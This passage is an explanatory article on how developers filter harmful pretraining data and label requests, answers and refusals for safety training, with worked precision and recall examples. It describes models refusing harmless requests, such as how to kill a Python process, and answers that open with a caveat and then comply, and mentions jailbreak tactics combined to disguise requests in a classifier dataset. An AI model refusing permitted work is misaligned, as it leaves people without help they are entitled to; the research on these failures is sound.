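# Harmful-content labels on AI training data and how models refuse

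## What is being judged: the training data, the answer or the refusal?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, some of it harmful, including weapon instructions, abuse and recipes for fraud. Before training, developers remove or mark text they judge harmful. Later, they teach the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The two steps are easy to confuse because people call both "safety" and both produce "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Developers judge a piece of text when they sort data, but a refusal is a model's response to a person's request, so the judgment about the text does not settle whether the refusal was right.

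### From raw text to a model that can refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes development in stages. Developers first collect and clean raw data. They then pretrain the model, which learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining is the largest stage and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

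Models learn those lessons in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller dataset, typically requests paired with example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. Finally, developers build the model into a product, often with separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

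Safety labels can be applied at any of these stages, but the amount of material to label differs enormously. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a pretraining corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for a model whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion text tokens and more than a billion images. That is too much for people to check, so programs do most of the sorting.

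Developers judge training data at ingestion, when they decide whether to admit collected data to the training set. A typical pipeline removes duplicates, discards low-quality text and applies a safety filter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the safety step commonly relies on heuristics (simple hand-written rules). OpenAI says it may use keyword rules, hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) and trained classifiers against illegal content.

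"Filtered for safety" can therefore describe very different amounts of filtering. For Beam, Reflection removed duplicates, sensitive personal information, and sexually explicit or similar "not safe for work" material, but put off detection tailored to individual harms until future models. A corpus filtered this way can still contain a good deal that another developer would exclude.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

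A safety classifier is a program that assigns text or images a harm label or score. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents on a scale from 0 to 5. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose the value at which a document counts as harmful, called the decision threshold.

Two measures describe how well the resulting decisions match a set of reference labels:

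precision = harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged

recall = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items

Their harmonic mean, F1, combines them in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that a collection of 10,000 documents contains 100 harmful ones. With the threshold at 3, a classifier flags 150 documents, 90 of them harmful. Precision is 60%, recall is 90% and F1 is 0.72. With the threshold at 2, the same classifier flags 400 documents, 98 of them harmful. Recall rises to 98%, but precision drops to about 25% and F1 to 0.39. By lowering the threshold, the developer removes eight more harmful documents but also 242 more harmless ones.

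Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the documents are. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a developer may worry far more about missing one weapons manual than about wrongly removing a few hundred chemistry lessons. Maini and colleagues wanted to maximise recall on unsafe text, so they scored each document with two classifiers and kept the higher score.

### What carries the label

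The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of threshold. In pretraining data, the usual unit is the document, such as a web page or an article. Each document gets one label, so a long and useful page with two dangerous sentences must be kept or removed whole. A finer method labels individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried both in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their token classifier uses the context on both sides of a word, because "virus" may refer to virology or computer security. When it flags a token, the developer can keep the token in the model's input without training the model to predict it, or replace it with a blank placeholder.

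Rathi and Radford trained models on data filtered by document and by token. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did and did less damage to ability in neighbouring biology, even though their document classifier had the higher F1 on test data (0.941, against 0.894 for the token classifier). An F1 score measures agreement with reference labels, so a classifier can score well even when the unit it labels is too coarse for the job.

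In post-training data, by contrast, a sample is usually a request with an answer, and a harm label can attach to the request, the answer or the pair. The same text can get a different label depending on which of these is judged. Maini and colleagues took web documents with harm scores of 4 or 5 and had a model turn them into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. In such a dialogue, the request is harmful and the answer is not. The dialogue as a whole could be labeled either way. It is meant to teach refusal, but a classifier that reacts to subject matter might well flag it.

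Longer conversations make it harder to decide what to judge. In Beam's safety training, Reflection included conversations whose earlier turns already break its policy, but trained only on the final turn, in which the model recovers and refuses. Anyone who labelled conversations by their worst passage and removed the harmful ones would discard these examples, which teach a model to stop.

### What counts as a refusal

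A refusal is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request. Compliance is an answer that does what the user asked. Over-refusal is refusal of a request that the model should have answered. These definitions are hard to apply to real answers, because a model often complies with part of a request and refuses the rest.

Some answers open with a warning and then give the dangerous instructions anyway. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, counts such answers as compliance. So does *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), because the harmful material did appear. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) has a separate category, partial refusal, for answers that express disapproval and then help. Refusal rates from these works are therefore not directly comparable.

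Researchers usually report two error rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, though some test sets contain only plain harmful requests with no trickery. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts indirect refusals as well as outright ones.

Neither rate means much without the other, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless. *OPIUM* (2026) reports a milder case in its test of a "refusal vector", an adjustment to a model's internal activity that pushes it towards refusing. On one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the adjustment cut attack success from 32.50% to 14.06%. It also cut the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that received a full answer from 56.29% to 38.36%.

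An apparent refusal may come from a filter on the input or output rather than from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. On one set of hard but harmless requests, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the filter, and retraining the model would not have removed that share.

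### Harmful text and good lessons

With the terms in place, it is possible to set the content of a training sample against its value as a lesson.

| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful text in the request, none in the answer. A good lesson. | Harmful text in the request and the answer. A bad lesson. |
| Harmless request | No harmful text. A bad lesson: over-refusal. | No harmful text. A good lesson. |

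Samples in the top row contain harmful content and those in the bottom row do not, but the good lessons lie on one diagonal and the bad lessons on the other. A filter that discards every sample containing harmful text would remove the entire top row, including the refusals that a developer wants the model to imitate, and keep the bottom row, including the needless refusals.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, citing earlier research by Bianchi and colleagues, that when refusals of toxic requests (the top left cell) make up around 5% of the fine-tuning data, the model often responds safely to around 95% of toxic requests.

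Labelling only the answer identifies harmful compliance (the top-right cell) but misses over-refusal. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a program. The model may explain the command or decline to assist with violence. Both answers are harmless, but only the explanation is useful. The paper also measures how well harm labels can replace refusal labels by treating every harmless answer as a refusal. Llama-Guard2, a widely used safety classifier, had an F1 of 90.8% at detecting harmful answers but only 64.1% at detecting refusals this way. The paper's own tool therefore labels the request's harm, the answer's harm and the refusal separately.

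Reflection judged each request and answer as a pair when it built refusal training data for Beam. A second model acted as the judge and discarded candidate answers that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones, which are the two bad outcomes in the table.

### The safe answer that is not a refusal

The table has only two columns, and some of the best answers fit in neither because they respond to a harmful request with something safe and useful while withholding the dangerous part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The model can answer directly, give a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, or refuse and suggest an alternative. If someone asks for the most effective strategies of car thieves, it may give a broad overview of commonly known methods,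 but not a working procedure.

The method particularly suits dual-use requests, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It also shifts the judgement from the request to what the model wrote. When such an answer is preferable to a refusal is a question of policy, but these answers also make refusals harder to count. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* counts an on-topic answer without actionable specifics as a refusal, while Yuan and colleagues can count it as a success because the model did not refuse. Reflection reports that Beam "refuses or pivots" on 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The first figure includes pivots, so it is not strictly a refusal rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise scores whether responses to harmful requests are safe, and assesses needless refusals of legitimate requests separately.

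The same document shows why a label on a sample can't determine the right answer in every case. OpenAI trained Astra to be more conservative with users flagged as potentially high risk and to apply stricter limits to users under 18, so the right answer to an identical request can depend on who is asking. A model's refusals also depend on what else it has learned. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that the amount of over-refusal caused by refusal training varied greatly depending on which harmless examples accompanied the harmful ones.

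A sample label describes content under a stated policy, while a refusal seems to depend on the request, the context and the whole of training. If so, a model trained on a cleaner corpus need not refuse better than one trained on a corpus with more harmful text. Researchers can test this by varying how much harmful text a model sees in pretraining, giving every version the same refusal training, and then counting both the harmful answers and the needless refusals.

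## How are documents and images sorted for harmful content before pretraining?

Developers use a chain of checks to find harmful documents, and they generally put the cheap checks first so that the expensive ones have less to process. Even automated checks become expensive on a corpus of billions of documents. Reflection started the web portion of Beam's corpus with 245 billion pages and still had 97 billion documents after it removed exact duplicates. Checking each of those at a tenth of a cent per document would cost $97 million.

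### Addresses, word lists and classifiers

The check that needs the least computation uses only a page's web address. The developer keeps a list of blocked addresses and discards whatever comes from them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models and their training data, found this method in RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models. RefinedWeb's developers compiled their blocklist semi-automatically. Other developers choose good sources instead of excluding bad ones. BERT, an early language model, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with no further filtering. For BLOOM, researchers held hackathons to draw up a list of approved sites.

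A site's address is a poor guide to whether an individual page is harmful, though. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives a page about how to vomit quickly and quietly as an example of harmful self-injury content. Judging by its name, the website hosting the page is about soundproofing, so a blocklist of dangerous sites probably wouldn't include it.

Word-list filters search the text itself and flag any passage that contains a listed word. C4, a cleaned-up web corpus from 2020, was filtered with the best-known list, the "dirty, naughty, obscene and otherwise bad words" associated with the stock-photo company Shutterstock. Such a list is fast and easy to inspect, but it ignores meaning. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran it over web text that mentioned named people, the five most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "dick", which is also a man's name. They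 also tried a list based on HateBase, a lexicon of hate speech, and its top matches included "slave" and "married to". A history of abolition will almost certainly contain "slave", and almost any biography might contain "married to".

A toxicity classifier weighs many words together. One popular type, fastText, represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists and applies a simple formula to the result, so it can process an enormous corpus with little computation. Dolma used a fastText classifier to detect hate speech. The Pile, an earlier corpus, used a tool called profanity-check. Other developers have used Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity.

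These tools often flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that, on the same web text, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. Different thresholds would change the counts, but the small overlap suggests that the tools also differ in what they count as harmful, so a developer's choice of tool partly determines how harm is defined.

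Most pipelines also include a quality filter, but it can let through harmful text that is well written, such as a polished conspiracy theory. GPT-3's developers, for instance, trained a classifier to recognise documents that resemble Wikipedia and other respectable sources, and discarded those that were too different. Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt two such filters. The version trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The version trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended removed 45% of sentences and kept 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both versions kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, so flagged material made up a slightly larger share of the remaining text.

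A large language model is often a better judge than any of these tools, but running one over billions of pages costs too much. Developers therefore write their policy as a prompt, have the large model label a few hundred thousand documents, and train a small classifier to reproduce the labels. They then run this classifier on the whole corpus. Maini and colleagues produced their 0-to-5 harm scores in broadly this way.

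Reflection used the same method to judge quality, and its results show how much the choice of small model matters. It trained two classifiers on identical labels and measured how often each ranked a document worth keeping above one worth discarding, where guessing would score 50%. Its in-house model scored 94.9% and a fastText model 85.0%. On a small set of cases chosen to be difficult, including well-written documents on taboo subjects, the scores fell to 91.3% and 74.6%. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public classifier, scored 51.7% on that set. A quality classifier that marks pages down for their subject also acts as an unintended harm filter.

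### Known images and new ones

Images need different tools, especially images of child sexual abuse. The basic method for detecting these is hash matching, which compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of abuse images that investigators have already verified. Developers can do this without holding the originals, which is essential because possessing them is a crime in most places, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

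Hash matching finds only known images. To find new ones, an organisation needs a classifier that judges what the image shows, but few can lawfully obtain the examples to train one. OpenAI released an image classifier in November 2026 that it had trained on access-controlled material from past cases, in partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, OpenAI's early tests suggested the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as its existing system.

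The average combines detection rates that differ greatly by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. OpenAI built the classifier to help safety teams decide which images to examine first, so these rates may not apply to a training set. But if a developer used a classifier with the same gap when collecting training data, abuse images of Black children would be the most likely to remain in the data.

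### What happens to a flagged item

The simplest way to handle a flagged item is to drop it. Developers have several alternatives for text, but no real alternative for illegal images.

Redaction removes the offending part and keeps the rest. It suits personal data, because a page containing someone's home address may still be useful without the address. Reflection redacted sensitive personal information from its pretraining data. Redaction works less well when the harm runs through a page's whole argument rather than sitting in a single passage.

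Masking, which Rathi and Radford applied to individual tokens, keeps the text as context without training the model to predict it.

A developer can also tag an item and decide later what to do with it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite Llama 3, for which Meta detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage. Tagging makes it easier to change the policy, because recovering a deleted document means returning to the original crawl. C4's builders gave others the same flexibility by releasing both a filtered and an unfiltered version.

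Rewriting changes harmful documents the most. A language model turns each document into something else, such as the refusal dialogues that Maini and colleagues made from the worst pages in their corpus. This keeps some of the subject matter, but it requires running a language model on each document, and any mistakes in the new text become training data too.

Finally, a developer can leave a document in the corpus but use it less often. Reflection divided its English web text into twenty tiers by quality, kept the best nine, and repeated the top tiers up to about twice. The same approach could work with a harm score, which would avoid treating a document just below the threshold as completely harmless.

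### Text about harm and harmful text

A page on preventing suicide and a page encouraging it use many of the same words. To separate them, Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft replaced the usual division into safe and toxic with three labels. A page is "toxic" if it is itself harmful, "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, and "safe" if it is unrelated to their listed harms. They apply the distinction within each of five categories of harm. A developer would remove the toxic pages and keep the rest.

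| Category | Topical: keep | Toxic: remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots and protests | Endorsement of terrorism |
| Ideological harm | An article on why some people believe the Earth is flat | Health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Clinical sexual health resources | Material that normalises non-consensual acts |
| Illegal activities | An introduction to ethical hacking | A guide to buying drugs on the dark web |
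| Self-inflicted harm | Clinical guidelines for eating disorders | Pro-anorexia communities |

The labels depend largely on a page's apparent intent. A tutorial in ethical hacking is labeled topical, although a criminal might learn as much from it as a security engineer. Sorting by intent makes sense for a developer who wants to keep abuse and propaganda out of the corpus, but a developer worried about dangerous knowledge would need a rule based on what a page teaches.

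The team needed human labels to check automatic ones against. It took a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might be harmful. It then assembled a set of 491 pages from these and some unrelated ones. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience, labelled every page in the set independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high for this kind of task, but experienced people working from the same written policy still sometimes disagreed about what was toxic.

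The researchers then wrote a more precise prompt for GPT-4o and refined it until its labels matched the expert labels well. On toxic pages it reached 87% precision and 79% recall, for an F1 of 0.83. Perspective reached 80% precision but only 51% recall. Because the researchers developed the prompt to do well on this set, the comparison may somewhat overstate how well GPT-4o does. Some categories also have very few pages, with only 12 toxic examples for self-inflicted harm.

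The prompt did not transfer well to other models. Its recall fell to 55% with Google's Gemini 2 Flash, 23% with the smaller Gemma 2 and 3% with a version of DeepSeek's R1. Mendu and colleagues expected a drop because they had tuned the wording for GPT-4o. Still, two developers could publish identical policies and end up with very different corpora because they applied them with different models.

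To train HarmFormer, their small classifier, the researchers used GPT-4o with this prompt to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a more recent filtered web corpus. They selected about 258,000 of these, leaving out most of the safe pages so that the rarer classes made up a larger share, and set some aside for testing. HarmFormer is a version of Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, and has 149 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It has five outputs, one for each category of harm, and each labels the page safe, topical or toxic.

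HarmFormer handles up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, so it may miss harmful material far down a long page. Halving the limit to 512 tokens lowered F1 from 0.85 to 0.83. The choice of underlying model mattered little. HateBERT, an older hate-speech detector, scored 0.39 before retraining and 0.81 after retraining on the new labels, so most of the improvement came from the labels.

HarmFormer found toxic pages with 88% precision and 81% recall overall, but its performance varied widely between categories. F1 was 0.91 for sexual content, 0.88 for self-inflicted harm, 0.76 for illegal activities, 0.61 for ideological harm, and 0.51 for hate and violence, where the classifier missed more than half of the toxic pages. Many of its false alarms were news reports that described a hateful act or quoted a hateful statement without endorsing it. The GPT-4o prompt had trouble with the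 same pages, so HarmFormer probably learned some of its mistakes from GPT-4o's labels.

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people. A test on OpenAI's public moderation dataset is a better guide to HarmFormer's accuracy, because the team had no part in labelling its 1,680 short texts. Of the texts HarmFormer flagged, 64% were labelled harmful (precision), and it flagged 84% of all the texts labelled harmful (recall), for an F1 score of 0.73. Perspective scored 0.66, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.66 to 0.70, depending on the instructions.

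### What remains in filtered corpora

Mendu and colleagues also used the GPT-4o labels on the three million pages to estimate how much toxic and topical text each corpus contains. Common Crawl is largely raw, while C4 and FineWeb contain pages already filtered for quality and for sexual and hateful keywords.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
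| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

(A page can fall into more than one category.)

The filtered corpora contain much less toxic sexual content, which the keyword lists mainly target. In every other category, FineWeb has a higher proportion of toxic pages than the raw crawl. Quality filters discard many shopping pages, which leaves a larger share of news, health and law. The researchers attribute the rise in topical pages to this shift, which probably also explains some of the rise in toxic pages. The rise in toxic pages also fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that flagged sentences tend to survive quality filters.

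FineWeb has nearly three topical pages for every toxic one. A filter that removed every page on a harmful subject would discard up to 14.5% of the corpus to get rid of the 3.9% that is toxic, and much of what it discarded would be journalism, medicine and history.

To test how models continue such text, the team then gave six base models the openings of 10,376 web passages. When the opening was toxic, the text stayed toxic about 76% of the time. When the opening was safe or topical, the text turned toxic about 12% of the time. Mendu and colleagues left training a model on filtered data for future work, so these figures don't measure how much a filter would have helped. The study also covers only English.

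### Rare harm and false alarms

HarmFormer's 88% precision was measured on a test set with most of the safe pages removed. Its precision would be lower on a real corpus, where harmful pages are much rarer.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
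|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,500 ÷ 14,450, or about 31%, so more than two thirds of the documents the filter removes are harmless. The filter wrongly removes only 1% of harmless documents, but that 1% outnumbers all the harmful documents.

In general, if *p* is the share of harmful documents, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless documents wrongly flagged, then:

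precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With the same *r* and *f*, precision would be about 79% in a corpus where 4% of documents were harmful, and 99% in a test set where half were. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of harmful documents in the data. In audits, too, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the estimated number of toxic pages when such pages are rare. The estimates for Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb may be somewhat inflated for this reason.

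The filter is still useful despite its low precision. In the example, it cuts the harmful share of the corpus from 0.5% to about 0.05% and removes only 1% of the harmless text. The developer can also send the 14,450 flagged documents, about a seventieth of the corpus, to a slower and more accurate judge. Without that second check, the loss of harmless text may be unacceptable, because the evidence suggests that the false alarms don't fall at random.

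### Whose text the filters remove

Concern that filtering removes mentions of vulnerable groups goes back at least to C4. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dodge, Sap and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that C4's filtering was associated with a reduction in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. Filtering with a list of sexual words is likely to have this effect, since some of those words also appear in ordinary writing about sexuality and health.

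Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters by running them on the same text. They drew five batches of about 103,000 English web pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release and used software to find people's names. They then matched the names with a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, that records gender, place of birth and occupation. Each batch contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify, which they divided by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" origin group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

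The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
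| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter (Reddit links) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Under each of the five harm filters, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men. The researchers conclude that harm filters always remove women at a higher rate than men, but this slightly overstates their results. The HateBase list removed more post-colonial men than Western women, and Perspective treated the groups almost identically. The pattern by origin is even weaker, since the Shutterstock list removed Western people more often and the HateBase list removed post-colonial people more often.

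The figures also don't show how many removals were mistakes. Among Western women, the filters most often removed the occupation "pornographic actor", which was not among the most common occupations before filtering. Some of these sentences presumably contained text that a developer wanted to exclude. But the most frequently removed occupations for Western women also included actor, television actor and film director, and for post-colonial women they included singer and writer. For men, the removed occupations were much like those in the original text.

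The harm filters change women's share of mentions only slightly. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and would account for about 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, which had the largest effect of the five harm filters. The quality filters have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The one based on Reddit links would raise women's share to about 24.7%, because it removed so many mentions of men. A developer who worries about representation should probably examine the quality filter first.

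The experiment also covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't test how filters treat pages that mention a community without naming anyone famous. It examines text about people, not text by them. A filter could keep every mention of a group's famous members and still discard much of what the group writes, for instance because it treats a dialect as a sign of abuse. The developers of Dolma checked their toxicity classifier on different English dialects, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception.

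### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely run such checks on a commercial model's corpus, because they don't know which filters the developer used. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and six other models did not mention filtering harmful pretraining data. Others described it only in general terms. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentioned "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality content, but gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. The survey found that developers of somewhat older models were more open, with several teams publishing their filters and data, and that developers have since shifted towards safety measures in post-training. The reports it covers run only to about 2024.

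In a more recent case, Reflection is unusually open about how it filtered Beam's training data for quality. It gives the volume of English web text at every step: 100.8 trillion tokens at the start, 47.0 trillion after removing near-duplicates, 14.9 trillion after simple rules and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier. Reflection also found that the standard rules many developers apply to web text would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in Beam's final collections of web pages on mathematics, code and science, so it wrote separate rules for each subject.

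Reflection's account of safety filtering is a single paragraph, with no thresholds, error rates or volumes. Readers can work out how much English web text Reflection rejected as low quality, but not how much it rejected as harmful or how much of that was harmless. The 80% to 88% figure shows that Reflection could measure such losses, at least for quality.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its image classifier, publishing precision, recall and detection rates by age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that companies avoid such disclosures partly because they fear criticism and legal liability. The classifier's low detection rate for images of Black children, which outsiders know about only because OpenAI published it, is the kind of result that attracts both.

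## How are requests and answers labelled for safety training?

Researchers who build datasets for safety training have to decide which part of a conversation to label and how many labels to give it. A single label can describe a web page reasonably well because the page usually has one apparent purpose, but in a conversation, what one speaker writes can change the meaning of what the other wrote. For example, "Yes, that dose should be enough" is reassuring after a question about treating a headache and dangerous after a question about overdosing.

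### One label for the pair

Older moderation tools score each message for toxicity and reject the bad ones. Ji, Liu and colleagues (*BeaverTails*, 2023) argued that this turns away many users whose questions could have been answered safely, so they labelled each question and answer together. The questions came mainly from a public Anthropic collection that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and Alpaca-7B, a small open model, generated the answers. More than 70 crowdworkers checked the pairs against 14 categories of harm. A pair counted as safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in all 14, meaning it neither encouraged harm nor led to an unsafe outcome. A hostile question followed by an answer that defuses it is therefore safe. The larger of the two releases has 333,963 labels on 99,734 distinct pairs, and about 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

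The crowdworkers also ranked competing answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness. The workers agreed on 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels but only about 61% to 62% of the rankings, so the labels are more reliable than the rankings.

Pair labels don't distinguish needless refusals from useful answers, which is a large gap for anyone teaching refusal. Refusing a harmless question creates no risk, so it gets the same "safe" label as answering it well. The labels also depend on the policy behind them. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation system that can switch policies without retraining, compared a sample of BeaverTails labels with another policy. Most labels that changed did so because BeaverTails labels the exchange as a whole or because the two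 policies divide harms differently. A smaller number were for answers that gave a disclaimer and then the instructions, which would be unsafe under most safety policies.

### Three labels

WildGuard fills the gap with separate labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. Three samples from its training data show how the labels combine.

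| Request | Answer | Harmful request | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imply that all Japanese people are workaholics | Does so, in flattering terms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Describe the "nature" of people from the Middle East, in French for secrecy | Declines to stereotype | Yes | Yes | No |
| How do I cut through the noise to find the truth? | Declines, in case this means bypassing security | No | Yes | No |

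The labels can also represent a harmful request whose answer is neither harmful nor a refusal.

Rao and colleagues built a training set of 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are requests alone and 37,976 are requests with answers. GPT-4 wrote most of the plain harmful requests, covering 13 kinds of harm from privacy violations to cyberattacks. It also wrote harmless requests that resemble them, such as how to "fire away" with questions in a debate. The team collected jailbreak tactics, the tricks people use to get around refusals, from real chat logs and combined two to seven of them at a time to disguise both harmful and harmless requests. Without the disguised harmless requests, a classifier could learn to treat any elaborate role-play as harmful. The rest of the set came from real user requests and older human-written datasets.

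The team sent each synthetic request to several models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply, and collected their answers. The same request could then appear with both kinds of answer, which makes it harder for a classifier to guess the refusal label from the request alone. GPT-4 wrote more answers of the kinds an early version of the classifier had got wrong, mostly ones that open with a warning or caveat and then comply. GPT-4 also labelled the open models' answers, and the team reclassified those that didn't match the intended label. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority label from human annotators for 92% of request labels, 95% of refusal labels and 82% of answer-harm labels.

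The test set started with 1,725 pairs, each judged by three people on all three questions. (The counts listed for the separate tasks are slightly higher, at 1,756 to 1,777.) On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was highest for refusal, at 0.72, compared with 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful answers. The researchers used the majority label, dropped items without one, and inspected by hand the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators.

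They then trained WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, to produce all three labels at once. The table shows F1 scores on the test set, including those for later classifiers from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Classifier | Harmful request | Harmful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard2 (2024) | 70.9% | 66.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4 (early 2024 version) | 87.9% | 77.3% | 92.4% |
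| WildGuard (2024) | 88.9% | 75.4% | 88.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 73.0% | 66.4% | not reported |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B (2025) | 88.1% | 77.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode (2025) | 88.9% | 78.9% | 90.0% |

Llama-Guard2's refusal score again comes from counting every harmless answer as a refusal. This method scores 82.2% on harmful requests alone, where a harmless answer usually is a refusal, but it also counts helpful answers to harmless requests, such as the question about killing a Python process, as refusals.

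The newer classifiers have improved only modestly on this test. Qwen3Guard matches WildGuard on requests and gains 3.5 points on harmful answers and 1.4 on refusals. Harmful answers remain the hardest of the three to classify. Human annotators also agreed least on them, so some of the remaining error may come from the reference labels. WildGuard was also less accurate on harmful answers when the requests were disguised, with an F1 of 68.4%, compared with 81.5% for plain requests.

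### How a filter can delete the refusals

Suppose a developer has 1,000 conversations for post-training. In 100 of them, a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses. In 40, the model complies with a harmful request. Another 800 are ordinary helpful exchanges, and in the last 60 the model refuses something harmless.

The developer first tries a filter that drops any conversation containing harmful text. It catches 90% of such conversations and has no false positives. It removes 36 of the 40 harmful answers, but it also removes 90 of the 100 warranted refusals, which would have taught the model to refuse, because each of them responds to a harmful request.

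With three labels, the developer can instead drop a conversation if the answer is harmful, or if the request is harmless and the answer is a refusal. To keep the comparison fair, suppose each label also catches 90% of what it should, has no false alarms, and misses cases independently of the others.

| Conversation | Before | Kept by the harmful-text filter | Kept by the three-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
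| Harmful request, refusal | 100 | 10 | 91 |
| Harmful request, harmful answer | 40 | 4 | 4 |
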